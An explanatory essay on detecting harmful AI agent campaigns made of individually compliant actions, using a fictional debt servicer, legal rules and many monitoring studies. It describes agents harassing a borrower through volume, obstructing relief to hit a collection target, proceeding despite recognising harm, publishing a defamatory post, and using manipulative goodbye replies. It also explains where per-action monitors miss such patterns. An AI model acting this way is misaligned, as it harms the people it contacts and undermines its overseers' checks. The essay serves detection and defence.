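# Detecting harmful AI agent strategies in which every action complies with the rules

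## How can a strategy be harmful when every action in it is allowed?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. Agents send messages, make payments, delete files and run other companies' software, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues note in *Auditable Agents* (2026). Companies that deploy agents usually limit them with per-action checks, which approve or block each action separately. An action can be a message, a decision, or a tool call (a request to another program). An action is compliant if it passes every per-action check that applies to it.

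Some harm appears only at the level of a campaign, which is a set of actions that together produce one effect, whether or not anyone intended it. The actions may be spread over time or across people, sessions or accounts. Thirty polite messages to one debtor in a week can form a campaign, and so can several hundred refusals to people who have never met. Campaign-level monitoring judges the actions as a whole, so it can correctly flag the week of messages even when checks on individual actions were right to allow each one.

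Checking that each action complies with the rules does not necessarily guarantee that the whole strategy is safe, a failure known as non-compositionality. Companies still have good reasons to like per-action checks, which work before the harm happens and add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that screened actions before they ran and kept a tamper-evident record. Such checks also suit rules that a machine can apply, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool.

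### The loan servicer

Suppose a loan servicer, a company that collects payments on loans owned by other lenders, has taken on 10,000 accounts already in default and put an AI agent in charge of them. The agent sends reminders, requests documents and decides who gets payment relief, such as a pause or smaller instalments.

The company is fictional, but real lenders now use AI when borrowers ask for more time or smaller payments, and staff review the cases in which the new terms are still too much for the borrower, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026). Carrington, which services $200 billion of mortgages, is putting AI agents into its contact centres to work alone or assist staff (Lee, *Carrington's $200B in servicing goes AI-native with Kastle deal*, 2026). *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls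 to late borrowers, partly through a randomised experiment, and found earlier AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Models have improved a great deal since, and in any case the harms below come from repetition and delay, which don't require a persuasive caller.

The servicer runs three per-action checks:

- Messages must be polite and accurate and go out at permitted hours, and the agent may not call a borrower more than seven times in seven days.
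- Document requests must come from an approved list.
- A refusal of relief must give an approved reason that the borrower's file supports.

Enforcing the call limit requires a record of recent calls, but the check still only determines whether the next call is allowed, and it doesn't count emails or texts. Commercial products work similarly. Salient, which sells AI agents to lenders, advertises that it automatically enforces federal and state collection rules on every interaction.

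The agent next contacts Ana, who is four payments behind. In one week it makes seven calls, all unanswered, and sends her fourteen emails and fourteen texts. All 35 contacts comply with the rules. On the eighth day, Ana pays with her rent money to make the calls and messages stop.

Meanwhile 2,000 other borrowers apply for relief. The agent asks for payslips, then for a bank statement. By the time the statement arrives, the payslips are more than 60 days old, so the agent asks for new ones. Eight hundred applicants give up. Every request is on the list, and any one of them would look sensible to a supervisor.

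That leaves 1,200 applications to decide. The agent approves 480 of the 800 from group A, or 60%, and 160 of the 400 from group B, or 40%. It gives a true and approved reason for each refusal, most often a short credit history. The 20-point gap is a disparity, a measured difference between groups in outcomes or treatment. A disparity alone proves little, since the groups may differ in what they can afford. But suppose group B's applicants would have kept up reduced payments just as well as group A's. Refusing them for a short credit history then denies them relief for a reason that has no bearing on risk.

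A supervisor who read Ana's whole file would notice the pressure, but couldn't detect the disparity from any single file in group B. The agent may be unable to detect it either. FF News describes loan-servicing agents from Chaseit.ai that draw on earlier conversations with a borrower but remain "strictly siloed to individual customers", so an agent of that kind can't compare one borrower with another.

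### Where such campaigns come from

A manager who knows the seven-call limit and the document list may have instructed the agent to use both to the full.

An agent can also arrive at the same conduct by pursuing a target. Suppose the servicer trains its agent to maximise the money collected within 30 days. Approving relief lowers that figure, while requesting another document passes the checks and delays the approval. Training that rewards a higher figure will favour the extra request, though nobody asked for obstruction. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer screen by screen, provides related evidence. In each task, the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own, and the danger is apparent only when a fact about a person on one page is combined with a fact about an object on another. Each task also has a twin in which one changed fact makes the action safe,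 so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything. The tested agents had the knowledge to recognise the harm but went ahead anyway. Because each SEAM task ends in a single harmful act, the result is evidence that agents will harm people during an innocent task, but only indirect evidence about campaigns.

A campaign can also arise by accident from shared data or incentives. Researchers at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander simulated 200 credit-scoring components that judged two groups of applicants with identical true creditworthiness (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*). One group had sparse credit records, so the estimates for its members were noisier, and the components marked applicants down for uncertainty. A local check tested each component for equal treatment but took that component's own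 risk estimates as given. As the components grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses, the gap in approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points, and no component failed a check. The researchers built the growing caution into the simulation, so the 41-point gap is not a prediction for a real bank. But the mechanism requires only worse data about one group and many components that react to it in the same way.

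These origins can look identical in the servicer's records. Ana's week contains the same 35 contacts whether a manager planned them, a collection target led to them, or three reminder schedules ran at the same time without anyone comparing them. Tracing the origin can take a long time. Responsibility often runs along a chain from user to agent to add-on to tool to outside service, and Nian and colleagues describe how a log can record the last link and omit the one that started it. A monitor can find the 35 contacts before anyone has determined their origin.

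Courts have already faced a version of this question. Ms Ferguson, a former customer of British Gas, received bills she called unjustified and letters threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. British Gas pointed out that a computer had generated the letters, but in 2009 the English Court of Appeal allowed her harassment claim to proceed. The court noted that the statute had no defence for "accidental" harassment and that Ferguson did not have to prove that the company actually knew, only that it ought to have known, according to *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a note on the case by the barristers at 5RB. The court wrote that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer," as quoted by Out-Law News. It decided only that the claim could proceed, and this was not a case of compliant actions, because the letters were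 by her account unjustified from the start.

Intent does matter afterwards, because it affects the remedy and, under some rules, liability. Depending on the intent, a servicer would discipline a manager, change a target or repair a data source.

Two other problems call for different remedies. The first is a check that misses a violation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, gives an example in *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, part of its debt-collection rule: a collector stays within the call limit but leaves one obscene voicemail. That voicemail is a violation by itself, and a better message filter would catch it. But no message filter, however good, would flag Ana's 35 polite contacts if it read them one at a time. The second problem is a forbidden task split into innocent-looking pieces, one of the attack methods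 in *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers. In that case, the operator's rules forbid the combined result, such as stolen data, outright. The actions of the servicer's agent, in contrast, together produce a lapsed application or an exhausted borrower, and none of the agent's checks has a rule against either.

### How to score a monitor

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 borrowers are under harmful pressure, as Ana is. A monitor examines each account's whole month and flags 80 of the 100, so its recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches, is 80%. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 2%.

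With those figures, a reviewer must open 278 files and will find real pressure in 80, fewer than three in ten. Harmless accounts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than true ones. The per-action checks raise no false alarms on these accounts, but their recall is zero because every action passed. Both measures are also hard to calculate in practice, because someone must first establish which 100 cases are harmful, and a real servicer does not start with that list.

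Obstruction is harder to score case by case, because few people could say which document request was excessive. A monitor can instead compare the agent's overall conduct with a reference distribution, the pattern of actions or outcomes that the monitor treats as expected. Suppose that under last year's human staff, 70 of every 100 applications took one document request, 20 took two and 10 took three or more, while under the agent the figures are 40, 25 and 35. A distributional trigger is an alarm that fires on such a departure, or when a statistic over many actions crosses a fixed limit, and it can fire before anyone has judged an individual request.

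The choice of reference matters as much as the arithmetic. If last year's staff had also worn applicants down, the agent's figures would match theirs and the comparison would not flag the agent. A difference from the reference can also be innocent. For example, this year's borrowers may include more self-employed people, who need more documents to prove their income.

### Is compliant conduct permitted conduct?

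The servicer can answer that it followed the rules. Regulators chose a limit of seven calls, and a company that builds its process around a published limit should be able to rely on it. If an official can decide that lawful acts are unlawful in combination, nobody can know in advance what is allowed. Debt collection also consists largely of contacting people who would rather not be contacted. Community Law explains that in New Zealand a debt collector may contact people in ways that might usually amount to harassment, because the collector has a lawful purpose, but may not do so once the person has paid, for example.

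US law directly answers the objection in Ana's case. The federal rule that contains the seven-call limit also bans any conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse" a person in connection with a debt. The CFPB gives an example very close to hers, in which a collector makes seven unanswered calls in seven days and sends multiple unsolicited emails in the same week. The calls comply with the limit, and the frequency of the emails alone would not be a violation. The CFPB still concludes that the cumulative effect is likely to be harassment, and that if it is, the collector has broken the rule. Staying within the call limit therefore does not guarantee compliance. The specific ban on repeated calls does require an intent to annoy, abuse or harass, but the general ban depends on the conduct's natural consequences.

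That rule binds only debt collectors. According to the Federal Reserve's examination procedures (2022), the term covers anyone who regularly collects debts owed to another person. It covers a creditor collecting its own debts only if the creditor uses a name that suggests a third party. The rule therefore covers the invented servicer, but generally wouldn't cover a bank that ran the same agent on its own loans in its own name.

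English courts take a similar position in harassment law. In *Iqbal v Dean Manson*, a solicitor sued a law firm over three hostile letters. Lord Justice Rix held that the course of conduct must amount to harassment but that each act in it need not, according to Craven's *Case Law Iqbal v Dean Manson Harassment by Letter* (2011). He gave the example of stalking, where walking past someone's door once, or phoning once and hanging up, may be neutral, but doing so repeatedly may not be. The court only reinstated the claim, and it thought each letter was arguably harassing by itself, so the case states the principle without applying it to individually neutral acts. American stalking law likewise covers patterns of acts that may seem "simply aggravating, annoying, or even harmless" in isolation, according to LibreTexts' *Stalking*.

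The refusals to group B are a harder case. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that in regulated finance the duties that matter often concern an institution's outcomes. They cite Britain's Consumer Duty, under which the regulator looks at what happens to customers, and disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Disparate impact has lost much of its force in US federal credit law. From 21 July 2026 the CFPB's rule expressly excludes disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

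The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's change in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, as Romero reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026). A servicer with borrowers in several states may therefore face a claim over the 20-point gap in one state but no federal action. It would still have a reason to measure the gap, because intentional discrimination remains unlawful under the federal rule and an unexplained disparity is a natural place to start looking for it.

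## Why do checks on single actions not add up to a guarantee?

The loan servicer's agent gave a true and approved reason for every refusal, but it approved group A's applicants 20 percentage points more often than group B's. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who simulated the 200 credit-scoring components at Santander, also proved that such a gap can arise between two equally creditworthy groups. They proved it with a counterexample, a simple system in which every decision passes its check but the overall outcome breaks a limit.

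### A gap produced by consistent decisions

As in the simulation, one group has sparse credit records, and each scoring component subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − (penalty weight × uncertainty)

Each component approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold. The local check requires that two applicants with the same score, in the same circumstances, get the same decision. Every component always passes this check, because its decisions depend only on the score.

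Suppose creditworthiness in both groups follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The penalty weight is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4. The standard deviation and threshold are illustrative, and the other values match the researchers' simulation.

| Applicants | Uncertainty | Penalty | Creditworthiness needed for approval | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
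| Full credit record | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 52% |
| Sparse credit record | 0.65 | 0.195 | 0.595 | 32% |

These figures are for estimates with no error. Adding random errors with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.65 changes the rates to 51% and 44%. The gap is much smaller but is in the same direction, and the components still pass.

The check compares applicants with equal scores, but the penalty has already given equally creditworthy people unequal scores. Comparing applicants with equal creditworthiness would reveal the problem, but a component has only an estimate of creditworthiness. The problem can arise even with a single component, and anyone who counted that component's approvals by group would find it. Checking each of a component's decisions therefore doesn't guarantee that its decisions are acceptable as a whole.

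A large population also matters because all its members can become more cautious together. In the simulation, this widened the gap to 41 points. The penalty weights started near 0.3 and rose over 400 steps in each of 20 runs with different random numbers. In the worked example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut the approval rates to 40% and 13%, a gap of 27 points. The researchers had limited the gap to 0.05, or 5 points.

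They then added a control on the whole population. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, it reduced the authority of the top tenth of components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052. However, the control was idealised, with direct access to the gap and no delay or errors about group membership. The researchers left the cost to the business for later study.

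The paper acknowledges limits to both results. The counterexample shows that compliance by the parts does not logically guarantee compliance by the whole, but not that every population of agents will fail. The simulated components are formulas rather than language models, they do not coordinate, and the 0.05 limit has no legal standing.

### Six types of failure

Unequal data is only one route from sound parts to an unsound whole. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish six types of non-compositionality, because they call for different controls:

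| Type | What goes wrong | Example at a loan servicer | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Properties of the parts do not carry over to the total | Each refusal has a supported reason, but approval rates differ by 20 points | Gaps between groups |
| Interaction-induced | Agents respond strategically to one another | Agents at two servicers learn to match each other's harshest terms | Coordinated prices or timing |
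| Shared environment | Agents that never communicate react to the same signal | News of losses makes every scoring component more cautious at once | Shifts that occur together |
| Cross-agent information | Shared memory or messages carry an influence from one agent to another | One agent notes that a borrower is "difficult", and others treat the note as a sign of risk | Traffic through shared memory |
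| Control plane | Valid permissions combine into an unauthorised chain | One agent may read bank statements, another may email outside firms, and together they send statements out | Chains of delegation |
| Accountability | Nobody can answer for the joint result | An application lapses after four teams' agents each ask for one document | Outcomes without an owner |

A campaign can be more than one type of failure. Ana's 35 contacts are an outcome failure, and also an accountability failure if three departments each ran a reminder schedule and nobody was responsible for the total.

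The researchers doubt that a company can, in general, rule out such combinations before deployment. They cite a result that it is Π3-complete to determine whether a sequence of joint decisions can ever lead to an outcome for which no single agent is responsible. In practice, this means that exhaustive checking becomes infeasible as the system grows. They therefore propose ARIA, an architecture that monitors agents while they run, partly with a statistic (M2) that compares observed with expected behaviour.

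### Would a more intelligent check help?

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that checks on single actions cannot guarantee compliance for one class of violation. In their example, an assistant that schedules meetings may tell outsiders when its user is free, but the reason a slot is busy must not influence which slots it offers. When the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. When the slot holds a confidential interview and everything else is the same, it offers slot 11. Either offer is acceptable by itself, and only a comparison of the two cases reveals that the offer depended on the confidential reason.

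The rule here requires the assistant to disclose the same thing in any two runs that are alike in everything it may take into account. A single run cannot break this rule, because a violation is a difference between two runs. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, no matter how capable the monitor is. Similarly, if a rule against discrimination requires the same answer for applicants who are alike in every relevant respect, one applicant's file cannot show a violation.

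This leaves three ways to detect such violations: accept some false alarms, audit comparable cases afterwards, or compare runs as they happen. None of the six guardrail designs that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. A difference between two runs is grounds for suspicion, but a conclusion requires a larger sample because language models give varying answers. A fair assistant may offer slot 10 in one case and slot 11 in the other by chance.

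Nine language models also served as monitors, with 30 trials each. When they judged the scheduling assistant's actions one at a time, eight never blocked a violating run, while Kimi-K2.6 blocked three violating runs and one harmless one. Yet all nine blocked an openly forbidden action every time. When the same models saw both runs together, which gave them the evidence they had lacked, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

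None of this shows how often agents misbehave in this way. In 80 scheduling trials, the hidden reason never affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's offers. But that finding came from a controlled comparison of the model's behaviour, and a monitor with access only to single runs could not have shown it.

### Experiments with groups of language models

Testing models separately may not predict how a group of them will behave. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, using teams of three different models drawn from ten that were current that year. Eight teams judged whether customers of a German bank were high credit risks, and twelve judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In one format the models read and refined one another's answers, and in the other each drafted an answer alone before revising it. The teams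 debated for up to five rounds and almost always ended in agreement. The researchers measured bias mainly by comparing results for men and women, such as how accurate the predictions were.

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo separately had accuracy gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 on the income task. As a team they had larger gaps, 0.133 in one format and 0.136 in the other. Another team did better than all its members, with gaps of 0.092 and 0.077 compared with individual gaps of 0.095 to 0.109.

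In the median comparison between a team and one of its members, the accuracy gap shrank slightly, by about 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. But at the 95th percentile the gap grew by 38% on income and 45% on credit, and at the 99th it more than doubled.

The single-team examples are weak evidence, since a rise of two percentage points among the 488 people in the income test could partly be chance. The largest increases can also be misleading, because Madigan and colleagues express each change relative to one member's own gap, so a tiny gap produces a huge multiple. Neither problem undermines their practical advice that a lender who has tested three models separately still has to test them as a team.

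Companies also divide decisions among agents for the opposite reason, hoping that a separate reviewer will catch bias. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested this in a simulated disaster where patients compete for hospital beds. Each pair of patients had the same medical condition and story but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or body type. In one arrangement, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the other, nine agents running on the same model divided the work, with four assessing, three allocating and two auditing.

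Over 192 episodes and 2,304 pairs, paired patients got different outcomes 6.9% of the time when one agent made the decision and 6.1% when nine agents split it, a difference well within chance. Some pairs may have got different outcomes by luck, since language models vary from run to run and beds run out, so the rates do not isolate the effect of prejudice.

The split did affect how often agents flagged decisions. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions on each of five policies, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. But 30% of the biased outcomes in the nine-agent arrangement received no flag. That share was 18.4% when the auditors could review everything and 43.8% when they could review only one case per time step.

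Overload cut the share of cases the auditors reviewed from 100% to 65.6%, but it did not noticeably worsen their judgment of the cases they reached. They caught the bias in 85.7% of reviewed cases, compared with 81.6% without the overload. Arslan then put refusals and decisions that mentioned a protected attribute at the front of the queue, which raised coverage to 91.7% with no extra capacity. These percentages come from only 70 biased pairs and one old, small model. Even so, a better auditor would also miss any bias in the cases it had no time to review.

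### Can the company just write the missing limit as a rule?

The servicer could forbid more than 20 contacts of any kind with one borrower in a week. A check would then block Ana's 21st contact. It would still approve or block one action at a time, but it would use a record of the others.

Pandey and colleagues found that tracking the total information an agent discloses can work much better than checking each action separately. They gave a calendar agent, running on the model Qwen3-30B, a limit on how much information it could disclose in total. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose left 20 violations, which is no real improvement. A guard that kept a running total left none and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

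A rule that limits a series of actions needs a record of the earlier ones. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper, proposes rules that take four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes, and a ledger that covers all the company's agents. Each rule returns the probability that the proposed step would be a violation. Ordinary access permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of action, so they can't express a limit that depends on history. For most rules, a running count or a yes-or-no flag can replace the full history. The shared ledger is essential when several agents deal with the same person. If three reminder programs each stay below 20 contacts, only a joint count will stop them at 20 in total.

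The memory may also be incomplete. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, collected cases in which an action looks proper to the agent but breaks a policy because of a fact the agent cannot see, such as something earlier in the session. One remedy, used in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), is a check that can return "unknown" when the record is incomplete, as well as "allowed" or "violation". If an outside firm sends the servicer's texts and doesn't report them, the right verdict on the next email is "unknown".

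The limit must also be on something measurable. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent and could turn 16 of them into exact tests in code, such as whether the agent quoted prices in dollars. The other four required a judgement about meaning, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly use language models to break legislation into small rules that a program can test against the record of a run. But de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that some principles, such as dignity, are hard to turn into a statistic. They add that every important action must pass through the control, and that the measurement must arrive early enough to prevent material harm. A count of contacts easily meets these conditions, but it is only a rough measure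 of pressure, since 15 contacts may overwhelm one borrower and 25 may hardly bother another.

A limit on the gap between groups also doesn't show which action to block. Suppose the servicer caps the difference in approval rates at 5 percentage points, the gap has reached the cap, and the next applicant from group B cannot afford even the reduced payments. The rule would block a correct refusal but leave in place the doubtful refusals that opened the gap. It would also make one person's result depend on group membership, which is close to what the Mortgage Bankers Association objects to in New Jersey's rule. A measured gap is therefore more useful for starting an investigation than for deciding the next case.

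### Do evaluators agree on what complies?

Someone also has to decide where the limit lies and what the rule means. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the written policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and found 17 points where a competent agent could defend more than one course of action. Some concern whether permitted actions may be combined. The airline policy forbids changes to a basic economy flight, but it lets the customer upgrade the cabin and allows changes to flights in higher cabins. It doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade the ticket and then change the flight.

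These gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at those tasks and 64.5% at the rest, while two other models' success rates fell by only about five points. When the maintainers revised the benchmark as τ³-bench, they permitted the upgrade-then-change sequence in one task and refused it in another, under the same clause. The retail policy also had two gaps, but the software closed them by changing an order's status once an agent modified it and then rejecting further changes. A company can sometimes settle an ambiguity about combined steps by making the second step impossible.

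Evaluators disagree about individual conversations too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on τ²-bench, which scores each episode by comparing the final database with an answer fixed in advance. Companies with deployed agents rarely have such an answer, so they often ask a language model to read the conversation and pass or fail it. The judge in this study, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2%. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark checks the database while the judge reads the conversation. In one episode, the judge passed a conversation that ended politely, although the agent had cancelled a reservation against policy.

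Im and a colleague from the same organisation then labelled 120 of the episodes independently. They agreed in 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied with the policy. After meeting to align their criteria, they judged the episodes again and agreed in 74%, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was still only 0.31. Once they had settled their remaining differences, Im compared the final labels with four automated evaluators. The evaluators matched the labels on policy compliance between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time, below the 68.8% that answering "compliant" for every episode would have scored.

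The human labels confirmed 11 episodes in which an agent changed the database when it should not have. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them when it did not have the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Im got better results with a simple rule that compared whether a task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The rule caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55, but someone must specify in advance which tasks call for a change.

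A high rate of agreement can also mislead when violations are rare. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two annotators agreed on 27 of 30 runs from a benchmark called ClawsBench. A committee of three recent models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, matched the human verdict on 24 of the 30 runs, but it found only one of the five violations the humans had found. In all these studies, the evaluators judged single episodes against existing written policies. The servicer has no written policy on how many document requests are too many, so it would have to set a limit before any check could enforce it.

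## How can pressure be detected when no single message is abusive?

Some pressure is obvious from a single message. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to his own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh thought that probably no human had told the agent to do this, though a later post on his blog is titled "The Operator Came Forward". Either way, a per-action check that read each post before publication could have stopped this one, because the abuse was in the text.

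A check of that kind would pass all 35 of the loan servicer's contacts with Ana, which were polite and accurate. This kind of pressure depends on how often the agent contacts someone, when it does so, whether it continues after a refusal, and whether it picks people who are likely to give in. The agent's log already includes frequency and timing. Measuring persistence after a refusal also requires logging borrowers' replies and deciding which ones are refusals. To check whether the agent picks people who are likely to give in, the servicer has to combine the log with what it knows about borrowers' circumstances, such as a recent job loss. The effect on the borrower is usually not recorded. The servicer's records would show that Ana paid, but not that she used her rent money.

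### The seven-call limit as an alarm

The US debt-collection rule, Regulation F, uses the pattern of calls to flag pressure, even when no single call is abusive. It limits a collector to seven calls to one person about one debt in any seven consecutive days. A second limit applies once the two have spoken. If they discuss the debt on a Thursday, the collector should not call about it again until the following Thursday.

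Under the rule, a collector who crosses either limit is presumed to have called repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass, unless someone proves otherwise. A collector who stays within both limits is presumed to have complied, and anyone who disagrees must prove that intent. Collectors are also assumed to intend the natural consequences of their actions, so the pattern of calls can itself be evidence of intent.

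The CFPB lists facts that can overturn each presumption. A collector within the limits may still have broken the rule if it made two unanswered calls within five minutes, made all seven calls in one day, or kept calling after the person refused to pay or asked for no more contact. A collector over the limits may be able to justify a call that the law required, or one that resumed a dropped conversation about a settlement.

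What the rule counts is narrower than what a borrower experiences:

| Counts toward the seven calls | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Calls that someone answers | Calls that get a busy signal |
| Calls that ring unanswered | Calls to a number that is out of service |
| Calls that reach voicemail | Texts and emails |
| Voicemails delivered without ringing the phone | Calls in the week after the person agrees to them |

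A borrower's consent can exempt many calls from a limit on call frequency. In one of the CFPB's examples, a borrower emails a collector to say it may call about repayment options. The collector then makes eight unanswered calls in three days, and none of them counts toward the limit.

The limit also applies to each debt separately. A collector with three of a person's debts can make 21 unanswered calls in a week and still be presumed to comply. The loan servicer's check is stricter here because it limits calls per borrower. But it lacks the second limit, so it would let the agent call Ana the day after a conversation. She never answered, so this made no difference in her case.

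Regulation F sets no numerical limit on texts and emails. They fall under its general ban on harassing conduct, and the CFPB says that sending numerous unsolicited texts a day for several days would probably break that ban, even if the collector used no other medium. A borrower can also tell a collector to stop using a particular medium, but a collector told only to stop calling can still send texts and emails.

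A monitor of total contact therefore needs its own limit and a broader unit. Regulation F already has a suitable unit, the "attempt to communicate". The FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*, describes this as any act to initiate contact about a debt through any medium. An attempt counts whether or not the collector reaches the person. Ana's week contains 35 such attempts.

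The CFPB has been loosening many of its rules, but its July 2026 agenda included no change to the call limits. The agenda's only item specifically on debt collection reconsiders which collectors count as "larger participants" in the market, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026).

General harassment laws set a minimum number of acts but no maximum. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions, and a court judges the whole course of conduct, as in the case of the solicitor who received three hostile letters. US federal stalking law defines a course of conduct as two or more acts that show "a continuity of purpose". Continuity of purpose would be easier to establish if a manager had planned Ana's week than if three reminder schedules happened to overlap.

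These laws can cover patterns for which nobody thought to set a numeric limit, but they are hard to use for automated detection. A monitor that flagged every borrower with two contacts would flag almost everyone. A fixed limit is easy to automate, but it also lets a collector know exactly how many calls it can make.

### Pressure after a goodbye

Dark patterns are designs that steer or hinder people's choices against their interests. Some block a choice, for example by hiding the way to cancel, while others pressure a person who has already chosen. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this kind of pressure in apps that offer an AI friend or partner.

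Researchers tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write most of the user's messages. After four exchanges, the user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

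A typical reply was "You're leaving already?", which would pass most message filters. The reply pressures the user because they have just said goodbye, so a monitor needs the previous message to recognise the pressure.

The researchers then measured the effect on 1,161 people, who each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60. The other four manipulative replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral one.

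Part of the largest effect is unsurprising, since people are more likely to ask a question after a hint of news than after a plain goodbye. But enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so this tactic doesn't need a long relationship.

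A monitor that relies on explicit refusals will still miss many people who want to be left alone. In three sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a recognisable goodbye. Borrowers may likewise stop answering without explicitly refusing.

Sales agents can produce the same pattern across separate conversations. In an example from *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark of selling skill, a simulated customer says they will think about a purchase. The agent returns with a discount, then with a remark about other satisfied customers. When the customer calls this "a bit pushy", the agent replies "no pressure!" and mentions that stock is limited. The customer then asks it to stop sending messages. The agent has made three pitches since the customer first hesitated, and a monitor could count them without judging their tone.

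### Can a monitor count manipulative messages instead?

A servicer could have a language model label each message for tactics such as guilt or false urgency and then count the labels. Manipulation benchmarks use a similar method, but it is hard to infer from their scores how much pressure real people would face.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, gave 660 prompts to 14 models and used three of those models to check the replies for six dark patterns. On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern being tested. The figure was 77% for "user retention", which meant fostering a false sense of friendship. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke these patterns, so the rates do not describe ordinary use, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Each test had one prompt and one reply, so it could not measure repetition, and the researchers acknowledge that DarkBench does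 not cover nagging.

Longer tests can find problems that a first reply does not reveal. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes real ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply broke no requirements but a later one did. Checking every reply could in principle find these violations, because each occurs in a single reply.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored whole conversations. They ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. They rated 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10 and also scored how well the user kept its independent judgement. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario, more manipulation was associated with less independent judgement (correlation −0.89). Of the individual strategies, emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation with independent judgement, at −0.81. Two blatant strategies, including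 flatly denying facts, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, while subtler ones such as flattery were common.

That correlation is only tentative evidence that counting tactics is a good way to measure pressure, because GPT-4o was both the simulated user and the judge. The result may partly reflect how one model simulates and judges people's responses to manipulation.

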